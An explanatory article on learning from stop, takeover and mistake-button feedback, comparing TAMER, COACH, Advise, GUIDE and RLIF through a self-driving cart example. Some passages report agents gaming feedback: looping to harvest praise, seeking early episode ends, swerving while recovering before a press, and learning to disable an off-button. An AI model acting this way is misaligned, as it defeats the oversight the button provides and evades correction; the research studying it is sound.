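# Stop and mistake buttons as feedback for learning agents

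## What a stop or mistake button is, and what one press leaves unsaid

A stop or mistake button lets a person watching an agent signal with one press that something has gone wrong. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses what to do next, such as a robot, a car or a program. If the agent also learns, meaning that experience changes how it chooses, the press can both end the current problem and teach the agent not to cause the same problem again. Emergency stops in factories have long done the first job, but teaching the agent is harder because a press carries so little information.

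A stop or mistake button takes almost no effort to use, which is its great advantage. The person only has to notice that the task is going badly, and need not be able to do it or to write down beforehand what doing it well would involve. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a button push as the traditional way of giving an agent direct feedback, with +1 for good behaviour and −1 for bad. "Press" here means any corrective signal of this kind, including a spoken word or a hand on the steering wheel, whatever the agent then does with it.

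The EU's AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and in August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 14 does not cover what the system should learn from being stopped.

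### Stop, takeover, mistake mark and undo

A stop only halts or pauses the agent. In the experiment behind *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and spoke a stop command when they saw it making a mistake. Software agents have the same control on the keyboard. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Escape key interrupts the model in the middle of a response so that the user can type again, according to the company's *Claude Code cheatsheet*. A bare stop gives a learner only the time of the stop and a record of what the agent had been doing up to then.

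After a takeover, the person controls the agent for a while. For example, drivers can take over from Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Much of the research literature calls a takeover an intervention. A takeover provides more information than a stop because the record also includes what the person did with the controls.

A mistake mark labels behaviour as wrong without halting it. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) describes a small car robot that learned to get through a maze from a person's facial expressions, which a classifier turned into a plus or a minus. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned well. So a learner can tolerate a fair number of wrong marks if they fall at random. People's real errors are seldom random, though. One person may consistently react late, and another may object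 to the same harmless habit every time.

Undo reverses what the agent has done. Pressing Escape twice in Claude Code opens a list of the user's earlier prompts, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both to the state at any of them. Anthropic warns that this covers only edits made with the agent's own file-editing tools, so files changed by shell commands stay changed. An undo gives more information than a stop, because the user picks a point, which indicates that the trouble began after it. But the user can only pick from their own prompts, and an agent may take dozens of actions between one prompt and the next. Rewinding the conversation too removes the faulty stretch from what the model reads next, so the agent can no longer see its mistake or learn from it in that session.

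### Reward, value and credit

Most methods for learning from a button press come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent is trained to make its reward over time as large as possible. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. A policy can be a fixed table or give each available action a probability.

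"Over time" needs a definition, and the usual one is the discounted return. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. Take a penalty of −1 that arrives as the fifth reward from now. With γ at 0.9 it enters the sum as about −0.66, and with γ at 0.5 as about −0.06. At γ = 0 the agent takes no account of anything beyond the very next reward.

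The value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. An action's value therefore depends on who or what acts afterwards. For example, the same sharp turn may have a tolerable value under a policy that straightens out at once, but a terrible one under a policy that does not.

That becomes a problem once a person can take the controls. Suppose a supervisor steps in and corrects every bad turn. The record will then show bad turns followed by good outcomes, and an agent that averages what came after each action will rate its bad turns highly, because the ratings include the effect of the supervisor's corrections. Off-policy learning tries to avoid this by learning the value of one policy from actions that another policy chose, in this case the supervisor's. One common technique weights each stretch of the record according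 to how likely the agent's own policy was to produce it. The estimates tend to be noisier than those an agent gets from its own behaviour, and they can take longer to settle.

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a work on systems of several learning agents, illustrates it with chess, where the only reward is +1, −1 or 0 at the end of the game. A player who wins can't simply credit the last move. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes the simplest remedy, which is to give an action less credit the longer before the outcome it came. This is crude, since the mistake that decided a game lost at move 60 may have come at move 12. Poole and Lee point out that human feedback reduces the problem, because people can usually respond soon after the behaviour they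 care about.

### A cart that crosses the line

One small case will serve to compare the methods. A delivery cart drives itself along a marked lane and chooses an action every half second. A supervisor watches, with a button. Numbering the cart's steps from 0, the run goes like this:

| Time | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.0 s | 0 to 3 | The cart drives normally |
| 2.0 to 2.5 s | 4 | The cart makes a wrong steer |
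| 2.5 to 4.0 s | 5 to 7 | The cart heads for the lane line |
| 4.0 to 4.5 s | 8 | The cart crosses the line as the step begins; the supervisor presses as it ends |

The press comes half a second after the visible trouble and two seconds after the end of the steering action that caused it. Readers can see from the table that step 4 was the mistake, but the cart has only a record of nine actions and a press at 4.5 seconds.

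### What the press leaves open

One press does not identify which action was wrong. Step 8 is the closest in time to the press but had nothing to do with the cause. If the cart had begun to steer back at step 8, a rule that assigned the error to the latest action would have penalized the correction. Whether steps 5 to 7 were wrong is arguable, because none of them was a new steering mistake, but a better driver would have used them to get back on course.

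The cart also can't find the mistake by counting back a fixed number of seconds, if people respond to real machines as they did in *Mirror Eyes*. The experiment timed each stop command from the moment the robot's program for the faulty action started, and it compared two designs for the robot's eyes. For one mistake, the average was 5.5 seconds with the first design and 4.7 with the second, but individual times ranged from 2.4 to 12.7 seconds. For another mistake, the averages were 15.8 and 14.6 seconds. These figures overstate people's reaction times, because an action can run for some time before anyone could tell that it is wrong. That hardly helps a learner, which can measure only the gap between the action and the press, and this gap averaged about three times as long for one mistake as for the other.

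The press also doesn't show what the cart should have done. Poole and Lee separate evaluative feedback, which rates an action, from corrective feedback, which also gives information about the right one. A press on its own is evaluative. If the cart could only go left or right, ruling out one would leave only the other. But it can steer at a whole range of angles, and brake, so ruling out a single steer leaves nearly everything still possible. A takeover provides some of the missing information. If the supervisor grabs the controls at 4.5 seconds, the takeover shows how a competent driver returns from the wrong side of the line, but not what that driver would have done at 2.0 seconds, when the cart was still in its lane and the right action was probably to carry straight on.

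A press also doesn't show why the supervisor objected. The supervisor may object to any crossing of the line, to this one only because a pedestrian stood on the other side, or to the cart's speed rather than the crossing. The press is the same in all three cases, though each calls for different behaviour in future.

People stop agents for different reasons. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each carry out 20 tasks alongside an agent that operates websites, and studied when and why they stepped in. Some did so because the agent had clicked on the wrong thing or was going round in circles. Others took over on pages the agent could not handle, such as those with drop-down menus and captchas. Some had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they cared about the brand only when they watched the agent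 choose. And some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, because an earlier attempt at the task had failed or because a mistake would have been impossible to reverse. The toothpaste case is the troublesome one for a learner, because the agent had broken no instruction. If its choice were recorded as an error, the learner would mistake one customer's preference for a general rule about shopping.

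Companies that collect presses in bulk have run into the same difficulty, and Tesla now asks drivers why they intervened. Since an update in late April 2026, a driver who takes over from Full Self-Driving has had to choose Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or record a voice note, before the prompt will leave the screen. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that some drivers tap an option at random to dismiss the prompt, and that a double tap on the microphone button sends an empty note and clears the screen. A compulsory label may be worth less than a voluntary one, since the data doesn't distinguish sincere answers from those given only to clear the prompt.

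California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report each disengagement. The old rule, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, covered only cases where the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control, but in practice the reports also included precautionary and routine takeovers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's 2026 rules concludes that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report only takeovers that respond to a malfunction serious enough to keep the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The change suggests that a raw count of presses is a poor measure of how often a machine goes wrong. But it was a regulator's decision about what to count, and it doesn't prove that an agent could learn nothing from routine takeovers.

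Silence, when the person could have pressed the button but did not, is no easier to interpret. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal model of people teaching robots in which each time step has a flag that is 1 if the teacher gave feedback and 0 if there was none to learn from. In the cart's run, the supervisor was silent from 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, while the cart headed for the line and then went over it. A designer who counted zeros as approval would record approval for that whole stretch.

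### Five views of what a press should do

Celemin and colleagues observe that the real objective often exists only in the teacher's mind, so an algorithm has to optimize a stand-in computed from the feedback. Designers hope that doing better on the stand-in also means doing better on the real objective. They disagree about what a press should contribute to the stand-in, and most of their positions fall under five views.

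One view treats the press as a judgement of what the agent just did, so the cart learns to predict these judgements and picks the action it expects the supervisor to like best. A second treats the press as a penalty, or negative reward, so the cart learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to one in the long run. A third treats it as the start of a demonstration, and the cart learns mainly by imitating what the supervisor does after taking the controls. A fourth treats it as evidence of what the person wants, so the cart should infer the person's aim and pursue it even in places where nobody has ever pressed the button. The fifth treats the press as a control that the agent should not learn from at all, because an agent that learns from being stopped could learn to prevent it. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), the simulated agent that met no interruptions in training never disabled its button when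 interruptions began later.

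## The press as a judgement of what the agent just did

A supervisor who presses the button as the cart veers towards the lane line does so because of what they expect to happen next. Knox and Stone (2009) built a learning method on this observation in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argue that an attentive person has already done most of the credit assignment, because they consider an action's long-term effects before judging it and give their judgement soon after the action. If they are right, a press is a complete judgement of recent behaviour, and the agent has no reason to add up the presses it expects in future, because the person has already taken the future into account.

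Treating each press as a judgement of what the agent just did makes the learning problem much easier. In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. If each press labels an action as good or bad, the agent can learn to predict these labels and then choose the action it predicts the person will like best.

### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone named their method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer has one key for approval and one for disapproval, and the program turns each keystroke into a positive or negative number. Knox and Stone assume that these judgements follow some hidden function H(s, a), which assigns a number to every action a in every state s. The agent keeps its own estimate of that function, Ĥ, and repeats a short cycle at each time step:

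1. The agent adds up the feedback that has arrived since the last step. Call the total h.
2. If h is not zero, the agent compares it with what Ĥ predicted for the action and moves Ĥ part of the way towards h.
3. If h is zero, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have finished training.
4. The agent observes the new state, predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

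The policy is π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a), meaning the agent chooses the action with the largest Ĥ in state s. The formula doesn't include later steps, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Even if Ĥ doesn't match the trainer's numbers, the agent behaves exactly as it would with H as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order.

Knox and Stone also found that their agents didn't need random exploration on many tasks. Each press against an action lowers the agent's prediction for that action until another action has a higher one, so a trainer can get the agent to try new actions just by objecting to the old ones.

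Suppose the cart's supervisor had pressed the button at the moment of the wrong steer. (In the run, the press came two seconds later, and TAMER would have spread the blame over several recent steps.) If Ĥ starts at 0 everywhere, the press pulls the prediction for that steer below 0. When the cart next reaches a similar spot, it will choose something else, but the predictions for all the alternatives are still 0. A supervisor with an approval key could quickly show the cart which one is right, but a supervisor with only a mistake button must reject the bad ones one at a time.

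A mistake button on its own causes a second problem. TAMER skips steps where nobody presses the button, so every label it receives will be negative, and a model that generalises broadly can fit those labels by predicting −1 for everything. The cart would then have no basis for choosing between actions. TAMER's early successes came with both keys, so they don't show that the method would work with a stop button alone.

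### A fast start and a low ceiling

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. An action was the final placement of a falling piece, and the agent made less than one placement a second, so the trainers could easily judge each one. On the trainers' third run, after two practice runs, their agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The best of the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison was clearing about 5 lines per game by that point, and the rest were clearing almost none.

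Some of those methods later far outperformed the human-trained agents. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best-scoring players, learned nothing useful in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the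 second for five attempts, after which it caught up. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

An agent can learn to play better than its trainer, despite the ceiling in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network that worked from the screen image, and had people train it on the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than humans and could often beat its own trainer's scores. Several deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270, even with days of training. People can evidently recognise a good roll without being able to produce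 one. A TAMER agent is limited by its trainer's ability to tell better play from worse. In Tetris, trainers presumably stop being able to do so long before an agent is good enough to clear hundreds of thousands of lines.

### Why the agent should not add up the praise

Once an agent has a model of someone's feedback, a designer might treat the predictions as rewards and have the agent plan ahead to collect as much as possible. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) showed that this can go very badly. People tend to be generous with feedback, and of 46 who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback overall, while the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they criticised even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

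Suppose a robot has to walk to a goal, and the episode ends when it arrives. If the robot can walk in a circle that earns more praise than criticism on each lap, it can keep collecting praise for as long as it stays away from the goal. Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits. With γ = 1, the circle has infinite value and every route to the goal has finite value, so the best policy is never to arrive. Lowering γ slightly doesn't help much. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may well exceed the value of any path to the goal.

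To see how common the problem was, Knox and Stone took the feedback models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a reinforcement learner maximise each at various discount factors. All 19 produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, as did 18 of them at γ = 0.99. But the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given a far-sighted agent different feedback. In a further experiment, people therefore trained agents live at five discount factors, in a grid of 30 squares. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers evidently noticed the problem, since most of those at the two highest discount factors gave more punishment than praise, and one at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

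Punishment alone does not work in every task, which matters for a button that can only signal mistakes. An agent that expects only punishment does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. This is fine if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but if falling into a nearby pit also ends it, the agent has reason to head for the pit.

A better remedy on the grid was to send the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let the task continue, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned well. When the experimenters blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successful agents at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, while no agent with γ below 0.9 did. An agent with a high γ can learn where it is supposed to end up, whereas TAMER learns what to do in each place, so its trainer has to teach it every detour.

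This success depended on recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is feasible for 30 squares but not for a city. When the agents updated mainly the squares near their own position, performance dropped sharply. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for applications at the time and left far-sighted learning as a topic for research.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

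TAMER assumes that a person's opinion of each action is fixed, or at least changes slowly enough for the model to follow. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's opinions depend on how the agent has been behaving. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones, and told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

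The first step of that route received average feedback of 9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good, on a scale from −50 to 50. The same step therefore received praise, on average, when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticism when it did not.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

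A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Q^π(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under the policy π, and V^π(s) is the average of these values over the actions the agent would usually take there. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

With some made-up values, suppose that at a certain spot driving straight is worth 10 to the cart, drifting slightly is worth 6 and steering at the line is worth 0, and that the cart drives well everywhere else. If it nearly always steers at the line here, V is close to 0, and a slight drift has an advantage of about +6. Once the cart has learned to drive straight, V is close to 10 and the same drift has an advantage of about −4. A trainer who first praises the drift and later punishes it is being perfectly consistent in these terms. The advantage of driving straight, meanwhile, shrinks towards 0 as it becomes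 routine, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. (They may also just be getting tired.)

The dog experiment fits this reading only loosely. A step that is no better or worse than usual should have an advantage of about 0, but people gave the "alright" dog −18.3 for doing what it always did. They also weren't harshest on the "good" dog, as they should have been given that it had got worse. The experiment is good evidence that people judge an action against past behaviour, but weaker evidence that they compute anything like an advantage.

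MacGlashan and colleagues turned their reading into an algorithm called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". Actor-critic methods have one component that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates whether things went better or worse than expected. If a person's feedback already carries that information, the person can replace the critic. After feedback f on action a in state s, COACH changes the policy by

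Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is a small step size, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the extra updates that more probable actions would otherwise get because the agent takes them more often.

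TAMER learns to predict the trainer's number, whereas COACH uses the number to make what the agent just did more or less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used a small wheeled robot to show how TAMER's approach can fail. They first used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for staying, and it drove off. That single reward was smaller than the large total TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered the prediction for staying below the one for moving.

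Criticism would have the same problem. If three quick presses had taught a TAMER cart to predict −3 for a swerve, one later press worth −1 would raise that prediction and make the cart more likely to swerve. With COACH, every press against the swerve makes it less likely.

COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer had built up from parts. The trainer was one of the authors and used techniques that suited COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an untrained person would fare with either.

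Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH algorithm, despite the "convergent" in its name, ignores the discount factor and can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives one-step rewards, or simple verdicts of right and wrong, rather than advantages. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, assuming each trainer gives one kind consistently. The policy gradient results behind the proof guarantee only a local optimum or a saddle point, which need not be the best policy. In their grid simulation, E-COACH did well with every kind of feedback, whereas TAMER failed with one-step rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

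### Advise: how much to trust a press

Neither TAMER nor COACH asks how likely a press is to be wrong. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, made that likelihood the centre of their method, Advise. They treat a press as a fallible statement about whether an action is the right one. Let C be the chance that any given press is correct, and let Δ be the number of positive presses minus the number of negative presses that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is right is then

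C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With no presses, Δ is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. If C = 0.8 and there is one negative press, Δ is −1. The two terms are then 0.8⁻¹ = 1.25 and 0.2⁻¹ = 5, and the probability is 1.25 / (1.25 + 5) = 0.20. A second negative press changes the terms to about 1.56 and 25, and the probability falls to about 0.06. If the supervisor is barely better than chance, with C = 0.55, two negative presses lower the probability only to about 0.40.

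An Advise agent also learns from ordinary rewards, and chooses its actions by multiplying the probabilities it gets from rewards and from presses. Suppose the cart's own experience gives a 60% chance of steering towards the line and a 40% chance of going straight. After one press against the steer, the weights are 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 for steering and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for going straight, so the chance of steering drops to about 38%. After two presses it is 15%. Enough contrary experience can raise it again.

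The formula's weak point is that it counts every press as independent evidence. If a supervisor wrongly dislikes a harmless habit and keeps pressing against it, Advise raises its estimate that the habit is wrong each time. Advise also needs a value for C. When Griffith and colleagues simulated a teacher who was right 80% of the time, an agent that assumed 55% got almost nothing from the feedback. Assuming 100% sped up learning in their tests, but they warn that overestimates can lead to bad policies when feedback is rare. At C = 1, a single mistaken negative press would rule an action out until a positive press cancelled it.

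Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger against three methods that convert presses into numerical rewards. Advise performed best in both games when a simulated teacher commented on every action and was always right. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise performed best in Frogger but worse than two of the three other methods in Pac-Man.

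*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, found that real people were better teachers than a simulated one. In the study, 26 volunteers judged recorded Pac-Man moves, and the learner used an assumed C of 0.7. On one of the two boards, agents averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with the volunteers. The simulated teacher followed a single winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves from other winning strategies. The volunteers were probably more tolerant. A press is less useful to a learner when it means "not what I would have done" than when it means "this will go badly", even if the person pressing is an expert.

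The volunteers' task was easier, though, because Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to judge it, and a cart on a road can't do that.

### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: ratings that drift

More recent work has moved away from the button. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people hovered a mouse over a scale while they watched an agent, which gave a continuous rating at every step. GUIDE adds each rating to the game's own reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum. A second network learns to imitate the person's ratings, so training can continue after the person has left. The trainers were fifty adults with no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm, whereas most earlier studies had fewer than ten trainers and often relied on the designers themselves. With ten minutes of feedback, GUIDE raised success rates by up to 30% over the same kind of learner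 trained without a human.

GUIDE adds up human feedback over time, which Knox and Stone's 2014 experiments gave reason to avoid. The design of the games may explain why it worked anyway. In two of the three games, the agent loses a point at every step and gains ten when it reaches its target. The human ratings run from −1 to 1, so even constant praise can at most cancel the point lost at each step, and the agent can't gain by walking in circles.

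The imitation network also has a problem, because people don't rate the same behaviour the same way throughout a session. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the data from the 50 participants and found near-identical stretches of behaviour with very different ratings. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring early on but later expect it to head for the target. MacGlashan and colleagues would predict this shift, though lapses of attention would also produce scattered ratings.

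Pref-GUIDE's answer is to trust a rating only in comparison with its neighbours. It takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. The clip with the higher rating wins, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. The program then fits a reward model r so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

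If someone becomes stricter over ten minutes, their ratings within any five seconds still follow roughly the same standard. Comparing ratings only within such short windows beat GUIDE's imitation network in all three games for the 15 participants who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. For all 50 participants, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in one game because some people's ratings were too noisy even over five seconds. Ji and Chen then had the 50 separate models vote on each comparison. The agents that learned from the votes did best, and in two of the games they outperformed agents with a reward that experts had designed.

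Voting works here because everybody wanted the same thing, such as finding the treasure. It would be a poor way to learn one person's preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste a shopper likes. The method also needs a steady stream of ratings. If a supervisor pressed a mistake button once in those five seconds, the ten clips would yield at most nine informative comparisons instead of 45, and even those would require assuming that the supervisor preferred every unmarked clip to the marked one.

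## The press as a penalty to be avoided in the long run

TAMER works best when the supervisor judges an action as soon as it happens, but the cart's supervisor pressed the button two seconds after the steering mistake. A designer can handle such delays by treating the press as a penalty and letting the agent find out through ordinary reinforcement learning which actions tend to lead to one.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *RLIF* with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid such situations. People can often detect a mistake more easily than they can correct it. The decision to step in can therefore serve as the reward, even if what the person does next is a poor example.

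### How RLIF works

RLIF, short for "Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback", repeats a simple cycle:

1. The agent acts while a person watches. The person can take the controls for a few steps and then hand them back.
2. The program gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last action before each takeover and 0 to everything else.
3. The program adds the new steps, including the person's, to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy on the whole collection.

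The agent gets no other reward, so nobody has to define the task in numbers. The value of an action is minus the expected number of takeovers after it, with later ones discounted. The best possible value is 0, which means nobody ever steps in.

The retraining needs an off-policy algorithm because the collected data mixes the agent's actions with the person's. Luo and colleagues used an existing one, RLPD, and changed only the rewards it learns from.

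### Working back from the press

In the cart's run, RLIF would put the −1 on step 8. If γ is 0.9 and nothing else goes wrong, the discounted penalty for step k is −0.9^(8−k):

| Step | What the cart was doing | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Driving normally | −0.590 |
| 4 | Making the wrong steer | −0.656 |
| 5 | Heading for the line | −0.729 |
| 6 | Heading for the line | −0.810 |
| 7 | Heading for the line | −0.900 |
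| 8 | Crossing the line | −1.000 |

Step 3 was not a mistake, but its penalty is almost as large as that of step 4, and step 8 gets the largest penalty. Raising γ brings the penalties even closer together. At 0.99, the value Luo and colleagues used, the penalties for steps 3 and 4 are −0.951 and −0.961.

The cart can tell the wrong steer from the normal driving before it only by comparing many runs. Suppose it passes the same spot 100 times, always driving normally at step 3, and steers wrong at step 4 in 10 of those runs. Suppose each wrong steer leads to a press four steps later and going straight never does. The wrong steer then averages −0.656 and going straight averages 0, so the cart has a clear reason to go straight. A press followed normal driving at step 3 in only 10 of the 100 runs, so that action averages −0.059. This small penalty gives the cart no reason to drive differently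 at step 3, because other ways of reaching the same spot would carry the same risk.

If the cart steered the wrong way every time it reached the spot, it would have no other action to compare with that one. It has to vary its actions or learn from runs in which the supervisor drove past the spot.

Algorithms like RLPD don't wait for complete runs. They repeatedly adjust their estimate of each action's value towards

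r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state that followed and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there. The −1 enters the estimates at step 8 and works its way back, reaching step 7 as −0.9, step 6 as −0.81 and so on. Once the policy goes straight at step 4, a′ for step 3 is the safe action, and the estimate for step 3 climbs back towards 0 without any further presses.

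Under the same formula, if the cart learns to steer back at step 5, a wrong steer at step 4 no longer leads to a press, so the value of that wrong steer also rises to 0. The cart then has no reason to stop swerving, as long as it always recovers before the supervisor presses the button.

*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robots, speeds up the backward spread by penalising several steps before a takeover at once. The last step gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get progressively smaller ones. The method also limits how many takeovers count in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for completing the task. In the cart's run, a three-step window would penalise steps 6 to 8 but not the wrong steer.

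### When the person has to step in

RLIF doesn't require the person to act well after taking over, but it does require them to step in at the right times. Luo and colleagues model this by separating the person's skill from their judgement. The person has a policy π_exp, which they use at the controls, and a set of values Q_ref, by which they judge the agent. They step in with probability β if

Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

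and with probability 1 − β otherwise. In other words, they usually step in when they think their own action would be better than the agent's by more than a margin δ. With β at 0.95, they miss 5% of the moments that call for a takeover and step in at 5% of the moments that don't.

If the person works this way, and would never object to their own driving, the policy that RLIF learns satisfies

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

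V* is the return of the best possible policy and V is the return of the learned one. V_exp is the return the person would get at the controls, and V_ref is the return of a policy that acted on the person's judgement. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from these last two policies. Luo and colleagues derive a similar bound for DAgger, a family of methods that imitate the person's corrections, but with only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. RLIF's guarantee is therefore at least as good, and it is better when acting on the person's judgement would earn a higher return than the person would get at the controls.

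The last term can be large. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies δε by 100. An agent that does slightly worse than the person would like at every step, but never by more than δ, receives few presses, yet its total shortfall can still be large.

### RLIF with simulated and real supervisors

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots with supervisors of varying skill and compared it with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. The scores below are success rates for the task of turning a pen in a robot hand. For walking and hopping, a score of 100 equals that of a strong reference policy.

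| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF's agents far outperformed their weak supervisors, but those supervisors judged better than most weak performers would. In the walking task, even the supervisor who scored 20 judged the agent by an expert's values. When Luo and colleagues replaced these with values learned from a walker who scored 10, RLIF's result fell from 103 to 34.

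Random takeovers carry no information about the agent's mistakes, yet RLIF scored 75 at hopping when the weakest supervisor took over at random. The hopping agents started with 50 recorded runs by an expert, all with a reward of 0, and some of the score presumably came from those.

One operator used a 3D mouse to intervene whenever a real robot arm seemed to be doing badly. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so no press could come long after its cause.

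Later work with more people has been less encouraging. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded 8 people supervising simulated robots over 24 training runs, and scored the robots' actions with a value function trained for each task. The actions scored about the same whether or not people stepped in. People were more likely to step in when the robot's prospects had levelled off or got worse over the preceding stretch. This contradicts the idea that people react to a single bad action, although the trained value function may differ from the values people had in mind.

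A press for lack of progress could still be useful to RLIF, since it penalizes slowness. But when four people supervised robots on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps.

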